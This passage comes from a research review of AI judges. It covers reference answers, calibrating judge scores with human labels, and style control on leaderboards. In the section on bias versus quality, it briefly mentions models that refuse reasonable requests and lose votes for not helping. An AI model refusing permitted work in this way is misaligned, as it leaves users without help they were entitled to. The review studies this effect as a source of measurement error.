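When the prompt merely included a reference answer, using GPT-4o's answer instead of the judge's own raised accuracy by 0.7 points. With the same GPT-4o references, RefEval's instructions added another 5.1 points. Some of RefEval's advantage over the plain prompt comes from better general instructions, so the fairest baseline is the detailed prompt without a reference. RefEval beats that baseline by 5.4 points.

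These results measure accuracy, not bias directly. The adversarial pairs come closest to testing whether superficial cues sway judges, because their worse answers may have better formatting or a more engaging tone. RefEval was 7.1 points more accurate than the detailed prompt on those pairs and 3.4 points more accurate on LLMBar's ordinary pairs. The accuracy gap between the two sets shrank by about a quarter, from 15.6 to 11.9 points. This suggests that the reference made judges less sensitive to superficial appeal, but the comparison is not clean because the two sets contain different questions.

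Stronger judges gained less from references. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself, RefEval scored 87.6%, compared with 86.9% for the plain prompt. RefMatch lowered its accuracy to 84.6%, so asking a capable judge only about similarity to the reference can make it less accurate. On the adversarial pairs, though, human corrections to some references raised RefEval's accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 points for four judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

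Weaker references helped less but did no harm on average. On four of the sets, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from the small model Tulu-2-7B, and 85.6% with those from GPT-4o. On open-ended tasks like these, a mediocre answer can still show the judge what the question asks for.

### Wrong and self-written references

A flawed reference does more damage when a question has one correct answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the references that GPT-4 had written for 40 math and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One reference gives the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3 because of an arithmetic error.

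The researchers corrected these references and added 160 business and finance questions with answers written by experts. Analysts then labelled 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect. The table shows three judges' agreement with the analysts when grading one answer at a time, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). The number before the slash covers questions the judge had itself answered correctly, and the number after covers those it had got wrong.

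| Judge | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.21 | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.59 / 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.34 | 0.74 / 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 / 0.07 | 0.47 / 0.12 | 0.67 / 0.57 |

Human references helped most on the questions the judges couldn't answer. A judge's own reference adds little there, because it usually contains the same mistake. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) similarly found that writing a reference first helped judges catch wrong answers when they knew the right one, but led them to reject correct answers when their own answer was wrong.

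Krumdick and colleagues also edited the human references to reach a wrong conclusion in the same style. Judges then rejected many correct answers. References taken at random from other questions did not have this effect, so a slightly wrong reference was worse than an irrelevant one or none at all. Correct references written by GPT-4o worked almost as well as human ones, which suggests that on these questions a reference's correctness matters much more than its author or style.

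The same study measured how references changed self-preference by comparing how often judges accepted their own wrong answers and those of other models. Judges were more lenient towards their own answers with every type of reference. Compared with giving no reference, human references narrowed the gap and self-written references widened it. As in Pombal and colleagues' coding tests, some of the gap may be due to error rather than bias. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports no significant self-preference among judges that had reference answers.

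However, judges don't always follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references for factual questions with wrong ones and tested whether 13 judges would grade by the new reference. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible mistakes.

With random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell by 27 to 49 points across four datasets, and GPT-5's by less than 3. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the new reference. Plausible replacements caused smaller losses, of 8 to 22 points for GPT-4o. When the new reference matched a judge's own mistaken belief, the loss almost disappeared.

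On science questions with random replacements, a stronger instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss from 49 to 34 points. Step-by-step reasoning increased the loss to 66 points, but reduced it when the replacements were plausible.

These results seem to conflict with those of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges followed wrong references too readily. The difference may be due to how sure the judge is of its own answer. The finance questions were often too hard for the judges, while the science questions concerned well-known facts. Lee and colleagues also found smaller losses on facts that change quickly, which a judge is likely to be less sure about.

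A judge may be sensible to overrule an absurd reference, but it could also overrule a correct reference that is newer than its training data. In either case, the error comes from the judge's prior knowledge rather than from a cue in the answer, so the experiment does not measure whether references reduce bias.

### A score attached to the reference

When a judge scores answers instead of choosing between them, the prompt often states the score the reference deserves. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) began studying this in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* after an example worth 4 points shifted the scores of unrelated answers in an evaluation of a financial assistant.

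In one experiment, five judges scored answers from 1 to 5 on two benchmarks, either without a reference or with one worth a stated number of points. The reference introduced a new bias: when it was worth 1 to 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the answers similar scores.

Adding a reference answer worth 5 points changed 35 to 49% of scores. Scores given with these references consistently had some of the highest correlations with human scores, and Li and colleagues recommend using them. Many of the changes were therefore probably corrections, so the share of changed verdicts is a poor measure of bias when a debiasing technique also gives the judge new information. *JudgeLM* (2023) had already found that adding references changed GPT-4's scores for most samples.

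The experiment can't show how much of the reference's influence comes from its stated score. The benchmarks supplied the 5-point references, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote worse answers as references for the lower scores. The judges may have responded to the quality of these texts as well as to their stated scores. Attaching different scores to the same text would separate the two effects.

### Questions with several acceptable answers

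Many questions have more than one good answer, including questions about ethics, where people may reasonably disagree. A judge that looks for similarity to the reference can therefore penalize an answer that is different but equally good.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at the company Hosho, tested whether a reference answer helps a judge find errors in news summaries. The judge had to flag sentences with errors, with or without the original article and a correct summary written by a person. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty sentences flagged and the share of correct sentences left alone. Random guessing would score 50%.

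Adding the reference summary to the article lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 76.9% to 61.8%. The judge caught more of the faulty sentences (93%, up from 84%) but also flagged more of the correct ones (70%, up from 31%). With the reference alone, its balanced accuracy was 55.2%, slightly below the 56.5% it reached with neither text.

This is likely because two good summaries can include different details. The judge may treat a detail as unsupported if the reference leaves it out, even when the article confirms it. The test used one judge and one dataset, but two repeat runs gave similar results.

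On questions with a single correct answer, the same researchers found the opposite. A reference answer raised the judge's balanced accuracy from 64.5% to 91.9%, more than the 85.2% it reached with the source material. Part of this gain is almost automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. Both experiments measured accuracy and did not test whether a reference made the judge less influenced by style.

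Even with a reference answer, a judge can be too strict about details. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an AI judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of all cases, and accepted one that people rejected in only 0.9%. It rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct, including some that agreed with the reference answer but gave less detail.

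One way to check a judge is to have it grade the reference as if it were an answer. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, does this with the official solution to each case. It also has the judge grade the official solution to a different case and an answer that only repeats the facts. These controls can show whether a judge gives low marks to the official solution or high marks to an irrelevant one, but not how it treats a sound solution that uses a different approach.

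Another option is to use several references. Shi and colleagues showed their 11 judges three at once and asked which answer best matched any of them. Accuracy on four of the sets was 74.8%, lower than the 77.0% for RefMatch with one reference. Judging once per reference and taking a majority vote raised accuracy to 77.9% but required several times as many judgments. The references all came from language models, though, and may have been too similar to cover the full range of good answers.

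### Training with a reference-guided judge

Shi and colleagues also used RefEval to train two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to 60,000 prompts, at a cost of about $40, and the models first learned to imitate them. Each model then wrote five new answers per prompt and judged all ten pairs itself, with the reference in view. The researchers then trained the models on the best and worst answers using direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer without needing a separate reward model.

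The table shows results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which AI judges compare a model's answers with GPT-4's. AlpacaEval's scores include a correction for length.

| Training | Llama: AlpacaEval / Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval / Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 / 42.2 | 48.8 / 56.5 |
| Then self-judging without references | 67.5 / 53.8 | 65.1 / 71.8 |
| Then self-judging with RefEval | 73.1 / 58.7 | 70.0 / 74.1 |
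| Then a trained reward model, ArmoRM | 73.9 / 58.6 | 66.8 / 72.2 |

Self-judging helped even without references, and adding them gained another 2.3 to 5.6 points, or 13 to 30% of the total gain from self-judging with RefEval. With RefEval, the small models were about as useful as ArmoRM for training, without the preference labels needed to train a reward model.

With references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, Llama's gains differed much more between the two benchmarks, at 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. AI judges grade both benchmarks, so some of the improvement could come from styles those judges favor.

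Judging a model against references it was trained on can also inflate its score. *SeenRef* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to copy individual authors, using an automatic score for how well a text matched the style of a reference. The imitations scored 0.32 below the author's own writing when the reference came from the model's training data, and 0.70 below when the model had not seen the reference.

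A judge could similarly reward Llama for reproducing DeepSeek's phrasing instead of for answering well. Judging against new reference answers to the same prompts, preferably written by a different author, would show how much of the reward depends on wording Llama has already seen.

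## Can human labels be used to correct a judge's scores?

Calibration adjusts the results after the judging is done, whereas the corrections covered so far change what a judge sees or how it reaches a verdict. People label a small sample of the answers the judge has judged, and the evaluator uses the differences between their labels and the judge's verdicts to make the adjustment. This works without access to the judge's weights or knowledge of which cue caused the errors.

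It is much easier to correct a judge's average, such as the share of a system's answers that pass, than its verdict on each answer. A benchmark may need only the average, but choosing the best of several answers or training a policy depends on individual verdicts.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose a judge marks each answer as a pass or a fail, and we treat human verdicts as the truth. The judge's sensitivity, q1, is the share of good answers that it passes. Its specificity, q0, is the share of bad answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge passes a share q1 of the good answers and wrongly passes a share 1 − q0 of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is

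p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1).

The formula requires q0 + q1 to be greater than 1, which means the judge must do better than guessing. It comes from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges.

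Suppose a judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 passes 60% of a system's answers. The corrected pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 50%. This judge overstates true pass rates below 75% and understates those above, because a better system has fewer bad answers to pass by mistake and more good ones to fail by mistake.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, skips sensitivity and specificity. It measures the average gap between the judge and people on the labelled sample and subtracts it from the judge's average on all the answers:

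corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers − (judge's rate − human rate on the labelled sample).

If people pass 50% of the labelled sample and the judge passes 60%, the method corrects the judge's pass rate by the 10-point gap, from 60% to 50%. It works for scores as well as pass/fail verdicts.

The two methods give different results when an evaluator applies an old correction to a new system. The table assumes that people labelled answers only from the first system and that q1 stays at 0.9.

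| System | True rate | q0 | Observed rate | Sensitivity–specificity correction | Prediction-powered correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled system | 50% | 0.7 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Better system | 80% | 0.7 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Equally good system with more persuasive formatting | 50% | 0.5 | 70% | 67% | 60% |

The sensitivity–specificity correction works for the better system because the judge's error rates on good and bad answers are unchanged and only the proportions of those answers differ. Prediction-powered inference fails because the average gap depends on those proportions. The gap was +10 points for the first system but is −2 points for the better one, so subtracting 10 points makes the estimate worse than leaving it uncorrected.

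Both methods fail when formatting biases the judge, because the old labels don't reflect that it now passes half of the bad answers instead of 30%. The sensitivity–specificity correction even exaggerates the bias. The first and third systems are equally good, but their raw scores differ by 10 points and their corrected scores by 17, because the formula divides every difference by 0.6. A correction of either kind based on old labels also can't change how systems rank, since it applies the same increasing linear function to every score.

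The remedy is to label answers from each system, or to estimate q1 and q0 separately for groups such as plain and formatted answers. With the correct specificity of 0.5, the third system's 70% corrects to 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 50%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest grouping answers by length or style, but each group then needs its own labels.

The researchers tested the correction on six models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the comparisons, and the researchers used a tenth of the human votes on each model's comparisons to estimate the judge's errors. The correction brought the average bias in every model's win rate close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the human win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

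### Is the judge worth adding to the labels?

An evaluator who has a random sample of human labels could average them and ignore the judge. In the worked example, 200 labels alone give a 95% margin of error of about 6.9 points. With this judge and sample, adding an unlimited number of judge verdicts reduces the margin to 6.0 points under prediction-powered inference but increases it to 8.9 points under the sensitivity–specificity correction.

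Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has the lower variance of the two in large samples if the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same source. They also study a version, PPI++, that adjusts how much the judge counts:

corrected rate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the labelled sample).

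Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value in the example is about 0.63, which reduces the margin to 5.5 points. Using the judge then reduces the margin about as much as adding 120 human labels would.

The sensitivity–specificity correction needs a more accurate judge to be useful. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat human labels alone, even in the most favorable case, a true rate of 50%. None of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

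The paper also gives an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. The example assumes q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7 and an observed pass rate of 30%, which is the rate this judge would give a system with no good answers. It is optimistic as a general guide, because 200 labels give an interval about 18 points wide when half the answers are good.

### From averages to individual scores

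Correcting a pass rate doesn't change any individual verdict. In the worked example, 25% of the answers the judge passes are bad and 12.5% of those it fails are good. The corrected pass rate of 50% is right, but it doesn't show which answers the judge got wrong.

In training, too, subtracting a fixed amount from every reward corrects the average and changes nothing else. In the formula for the ideal policy given earlier, the subtraction multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor, which cancels out. If the judge overrates bulleted answers, the policy will still learn to use bullets.

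Score calibration fits a function that turns each raw score into an estimate of the human score. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares two such functions on a five-point scale. One is a straight line, α + β × score, where α corrects a judge that is too strict or lenient and β corrects one that spreads its scores too little or too much. The other is a flow, in which a small neural network moves the score in many small steps, so it can fit a curved relationship between the judge's scores and human scores.

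The experiment used 1,700 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, including 200 for the test set. GPT-4's ratings stood in for human ones. The judge was a simulation that scored too low, bunched its scores together and gave some answers a bonus for verbosity.

| Correction | Labels | Error in the average | Average error per answer | Correlation with reference | Mismatch in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
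| None | – | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Line | 100 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Line | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Flow | 100 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Flow | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

The last column compares the overall spread of the corrected scores with that of the reference scores, where zero is a perfect match. With 100 labels, the line removed about 95% of the error in the average but only half of the error on individual answers. Another 1,400 labels didn't improve the line, because it has only two adjustable parameters. The flow kept improving with more labels, and Morandi recommends it once an evaluator has about 1,000.

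That advice needs testing on a real judge. Morandi built a curve into the simulated judge's scores that no straight line could fit, which gave the flow an advantage. The flow results also come from a single run.

Neither function could remove the verbosity bonus specifically, because each took only the raw score as input. If a padded answer and a better, shorter one both get a 4, they also get the same corrected score.

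### The occupational audit

Morandi points out that a "corrector" could get the average exactly right by giving every answer the same score. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, October 2026), an audit of AI judges, found that this constant score is competitive with real calibration. The audit drew on 45,796 ratings by US workers of AI responses to tasks from their own occupations, on a nine-point scale where 7 meant usable without edits. It tested 33 judge configurations, built from six model families, on 4,501 of these ratings.

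Workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable. The judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave nearly everything the same score. Judges that ranked responses well didn't necessarily give scores that were right on average. Opus and a fine-tuned Qwen model agreed with workers about equally often on which of two responses was better, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart.

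The researchers then calibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a function that never falls as the judge's score rises. They fitted it on some tasks and tested it on others. For the 32 configurations with nearly complete data, the average bias shrank to at most 0.003 points. But even the best of the calibrated scores explained only 8.5% of the variance in workers' ratings, and the typical error was 1.85 points, barely less than the ratings' spread of 1.94 points.

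Calibrating the average score didn't fix the acceptance rate either. When Lyu and Thompson counted calibrated scores of 7 or higher as acceptable, the acceptance rate for the typical configuration was still off by 10.7 percentage points. Because the judges' scores contain so little information about individual ratings, calibration pulls the scores towards the overall average, which is just below 7. In the extreme case, a predictor that always gives the average rating from the training data has almost no bias but accepts no responses.

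Directly calibrating the probability of acceptance reduced the error in the overall acceptance rate to at most 0.1 points. But assigning every response the same probability did about as well. If people accept about 61% of the labelled responses, an evaluator can give every new response a 61% chance of acceptance and get the overall rate nearly right without a judge. This method doesn't separate good responses from bad ones, so a small error in the overall rate is no evidence that a calibrated judge can separate them.

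Prediction-powered inference improved precision little here for the same reason. A judge whose scores explain 8.5% of the variance can reduce the uncertainty of an estimate by at most 4.3%, about as much as 9% more labels would. In practice, the version fitted and tested on separate tasks was typically no more precise than human labels alone, and its confidence intervals were wider.

Some of the unexplained variance comes from noise in the human ratings. Only one worker rated each response, and another might have disagreed, so even a perfect judge of quality would explain well under 100% of the variance. The audit can't separate this noise from the judges' errors. Still, a simple word-count model trained on the workers' ratings picked the preferred response 64.3% of the time, against 65.8% for the best judge, so even the best judge improved little on a crude method.

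### CaLLM: correcting groups of similar cases

Calibration needs more information than the judge's score to correct a cue's effect on individual verdicts. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses regression on measured style features. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (Stradiotti and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a method called CaLLM, which looks for groups of comparisons in which the judge is wrong in the same way.

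For example, suppose the first answer is much longer than the second in a group of comparisons. The judge is 80% confident in the first answer, but people choose it only 65% of the time. The judge is overconfident by 15 points, and a correction can lower its confidence for this group without changing it elsewhere. CaLLM measures the bias for a group as the largest such gap across levels of confidence. It is designed to make the gaps small for many overlapping groups at once, which is called multicalibration.

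The judge states its confidence that the first answer is better. A language model turns both answers into lists of numbers that represent their content and style, and CaLLM takes the difference between the lists and compresses it. An algorithm then uses the compressed difference, the judge's confidence and the human labels to find groups with systematic errors and correct those errors. The evaluator doesn't have to name the groups, though naming them can help.

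Stradiotti and colleagues tested CaLLM on five datasets of 709 to 73,900 labelled pairs, training on four-fifths of each and testing on the rest. CaLLM reduced calibration error by a median of 64% for groups based on position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best competing methods reduced it by 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points. When the researchers gave the algorithm information about which answer was longer, calibration error for the length groups fell by about another third on average.

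The method needs many labels. Its remaining position error was 2.8% on the largest dataset but 13.4% on the smallest, and Stradiotti and colleagues warn that its guarantees are weaker for rare groups. It can also miss a bias that leaves no pattern in the numbers representing the answers.

A more basic limitation is that CaLLM defines bias as a departure from human preferences. If voters favor long answers, a judge calibrated to their votes should favor them too. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from learning voters' preferences, including stylistic ones. So far, bias has meant the effect of length on scores when quality is held fixed. Removing that effect would require human labels that are free of it.

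### A judge's favorite numbers

Other methods try to reduce the need for labels. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, estimate which scores a judge prefers regardless of the text. They ask the judge for a random number within the scoring range, using ten different wordings, and average the probabilities it gives to each number. An unbiased judge would give them all the same probability. The correction for a score y is

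B(y) = log(uniform probability) − log(judge's probability of y),

and the researchers add λ × B(y) to the judge's raw preference for y when it scores a real text. If a judge picks 4 from a five-point range 40% of the time instead of 20%, then λ = 1 halves the weight of 4 before the probabilities are rescaled. Human labels are needed only to choose λ, and the experiments used 208 to 1,500 of them.

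The results on five small open models were mixed. When the random-number prompt also described the scoring task, the average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for judging whether two sentences have similar meanings. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from one Llama model whose correlation had started near zero.

When the judges rated the helpfulness of AI answers, the correlation rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. Most of the judges overused the score 3 on this task, but they didn't favor 3 when picking random numbers. The correction therefore pushed even more answers towards 3. A judge's preference for certain scores, when measured without a real answer to judge, may not be the preference that distorts its ratings.

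### Consensus without human labels

Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment (UDA) replaces human labels with the consensus of several judges. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had ten models answer the same prompts and compare pairs of one another's answers. Each judge's verdicts produce a set of Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the winner of each comparison gains points and the loser loses them.

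A small neural network compares the two answers with each other and with the judge's own answer to the prompt. It then sets how many points are at stake and replaces the win or loss with a softer result, such as 0.7 against 0.3. For instance, the network can discount a win as possible self-preference if the winning answer closely resembles the judge's own. The researchers trained the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average ratings of all ten judges.

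On 100 new prompts, UDA reduced the spread between the judges' ratings by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. The human labels were used only for testing. But the plain average of the ten judges' original ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so an evaluator who can run all ten would do better to average them. UDA is more useful for correcting a single judge after the network has been trained.

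When Zhang and colleagues removed the comparison with the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with each other even more closely, but their correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, lower than with no correction.

Consensus also can't remove a bias that the judges share. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the method, that pulling judges towards their average never increases their total bias. But if all the judges are biased in the same direction, this doesn't reduce the total either. For example, moving each of Soumik's five judges halfway to their average formatting score of 0.53 would raise GPT-4o's score from 0.10 to about 0.32 and leave the average unchanged.

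## What does style control change on a leaderboard?

A judge calibrated to human votes also learns the voters' style preferences. Style control instead tries to remove those preferences from a ranking. It estimates how much length and formatting affect the votes on a leaderboard, then subtracts that effect from each system's rating. It needs no extra labels because the estimate comes from the same votes as the ranking. The method works on both human votes and AI judges' verdicts.

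### The Bradley–Terry model with a style term

Leaderboards of this kind usually turn votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model mentioned earlier. With β for a system's strength, it assumes that

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B.

A logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Leaderboards then rescale them:

rating = 1000 + 400 × β ÷ ln 10.

On this scale, a system rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

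Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × header difference + γ₃ × list difference + γ₄ × bold difference.

The regression estimates the strengths and the γ coefficients together, and the leaderboard ranks systems by strength alone.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the post that introduced style control on Chatbot Arena, defines each difference in proportion to the total:

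(feature of A − feature of B) ÷ (feature of A + feature of B).

An extra 20 tokens therefore count as 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. The researchers then standardize these values so that one unit is one standard deviation and the coefficients are comparable.

The coefficient for length was 0.249. In an even contest, an answer that is one unit longer would win about 56% of the time, which is equivalent to 43 rating points. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019) are together equivalent to 13 points. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient then included some of the effect of length.

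Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, a lead of 70 points. If A's answers are always one unit longer, length accounts for 43 of those points and the lead shrinks to 27. If they are always two units longer, A falls 16 points behind B despite winning most of the votes.

The regression can separate the effect of length from a system's strength only because the length of a system's answers varies from question to question. If system A beats system B more often when A's answer is longer, the length coefficient goes up. The regression then applies that coefficient to every system on the leaderboard.

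### From AlpacaEval to the default ranking

Style control grew out of the length correction on AlpacaEval. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the AI judge's verdicts, with a term for the difference in length between the two answers. They then calculated each model's length-controlled win rate, which is how often it would have won if its answers had been as long as its opponent's. The length term flattens out for large differences, so the correction for an enormous answer is only slightly larger than for a very long one.

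LMSYS applied the idea to Chatbot Arena's human votes in August 2024. The top two models kept their places. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. (The post also says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its own overall table has the model in 6th place both times.)

These results depend on which features the regression includes. Claude 3 Opus would have ranked 14th if the regression had controlled only for length, and 8th if it had controlled only for formatting.

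In April 2025 Arena, as the site is now called, added two features to its style controls: the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which Gemini 2.0 Flash classified from "very negative" to "very positive". Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The site said Meta had customized that version of Llama "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

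Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. The style-controlled view has been the default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that the search leaderboard became an exception to the default in August 2025, when the site switched it to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model after noticing that style had different effects on answers based on web searches. In May 2026 the site added two terms unrelated to style to correct biases in a new kind of vote collected in the middle of a conversation. One corrects for the advantage of the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage of a model from the same developer as the earlier answers. In principle, a regression can adjust for any cue recorded for every vote.

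### How far human-voted rankings move

The largest recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), covers about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Controlling for formatting alone hardly changed the ratings overall, and the adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.985 with the originals. But many of the ratings are close together, so small changes moved some models many places in the ranking. Mistral Large 2512 fell from 3rd to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th.

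The researchers then added controls for length, readability, variety of vocabulary and sentence structure. With all these controls, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell by 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose by 43.

Compar:IA's public leaderboard has style control on by default. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed 4th. The public leaderboard uses different votes and rules from the research analysis, so their ranks are not directly comparable. In both, however, which model looks best depends heavily on whether style control is on.

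RSI Arena is a much smaller test. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same NVIDIA base model, and people compared the assistants in blind votes. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it before people voted again. NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same base model, took part in both rounds as a reference.

The researchers estimated the style coefficients separately in each round. The table shows them in rating points per unit of difference, with 95% intervals, next to the 2024 values from Chatbot Arena.

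| Feature | First round (795 votes) | Second round (1,096 votes) | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 29 (−6 to 64) | 68 (42 to 97) | 43 |
| Lists | 51 (20 to 84) | 39 (11 to 64) | 5 |
| Headers | −1 (−33 to 30) | 20 (−3 to 44) | 4 |
| Bold text | 39 (5 to 77) | −1 (−28 to 28) | 3 |

The length coefficient behind these figures rose from 0.169 in the first round to 0.394 in the second. Much of that difference may be noise, since LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that coefficients were fairly stable over time in a far larger set of votes. Even with a sound method, the correction can be badly wrong on a leaderboard with few votes.

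The next table gives the ratings of three of the models, without style control before the slash and with it after.

| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's assistant | 1,182 / 1,094 | 1,134 / 1,054 |
| Trained by GPT-6 Astra | 1,161 / 1,095 | 1,041 / 1,061 |
| Trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 796 / 887 | 1,053 / 1,019 |

In the second round, NVIDIA's assistant was 93 points ahead of the Astra-trained model without style control and 7 points behind with it. In an extra set of 65 direct contests between the two, some with web search, voters chose NVIDIA's assistant 39 times and the Astra-trained model 18 times. The uncontrolled ratings are therefore the better guide to which assistant people will choose. The controlled ratings estimate which one they would choose if both wrote answers of the same length and format.

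### Arena-Hard and other AI verdicts

A leaderboard that uses an AI judge needs its own style coefficients, because AI judges don't weigh style as people do. In Soumik's test of equally good answers, people preferred Markdown by about 0.3 on the log-odds scale, while four of the five judges preferred it by 1.0 to 3.5. A correction estimated from human votes would leave most of those four judges' formatting bias in place.

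Huang and colleagues also tested the ten trained models on Arena-Hard, an AI-judged benchmark, which allows a rough check of whether the AI judge favors the same styles as voters. In the first round, Arena-Hard scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings before style control. Recalculating it from the published numbers with style-controlled ratings gives about 0.69. A drop would be expected if the judge and voters liked similar styles. But in the second round the correlation is about 0.4 with or without style control, and ten models are too few to be sure.

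Even close agreement with voters wouldn't show that an AI-judged benchmark measures quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

### Bias or quality?

Style control removes the whole measured effect of length and formatting. LMSYS acknowledges that this may be wrong, because the analysis is observational and length can correlate with quality. For example, an answer to a reasoning question that shows its steps is both longer and more likely to be right.

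Refusals cause a similar problem. When a model refuses a reasonable request, its answer is short and loses the vote because it doesn't help. The regression accounts for the answer's length but not the refusal, so the loss raises the length coefficient. This lowers the ratings of all models that write long answers, including those whose extra length is useful.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes loading time among its style controls. Users saw both answers load in real time and tended to prefer the slower one, which Scale AI suggests may be because people associate a longer wait with more careful thought. With that control alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from 2nd to 7th, while the version without extended thinking fell only from 2nd to 4th. But extended thinking did help Claude models on difficult questions. If slow answers are sometimes better because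 the model reasoned for longer, controlling for loading time also removes some of the benefit of reasoning.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that controlling for formatting slightly lowered the leaderboard's correlation with all seven benchmarks they checked. These benchmarks don't depend on votes, so the correlation should have risen if style control mainly removed bias. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, fell from 0.717 to 0.703 across 38 models. None of the differences was large enough to rule out chance, and the comparison left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, two of the models that moved most on the public leaderboard.

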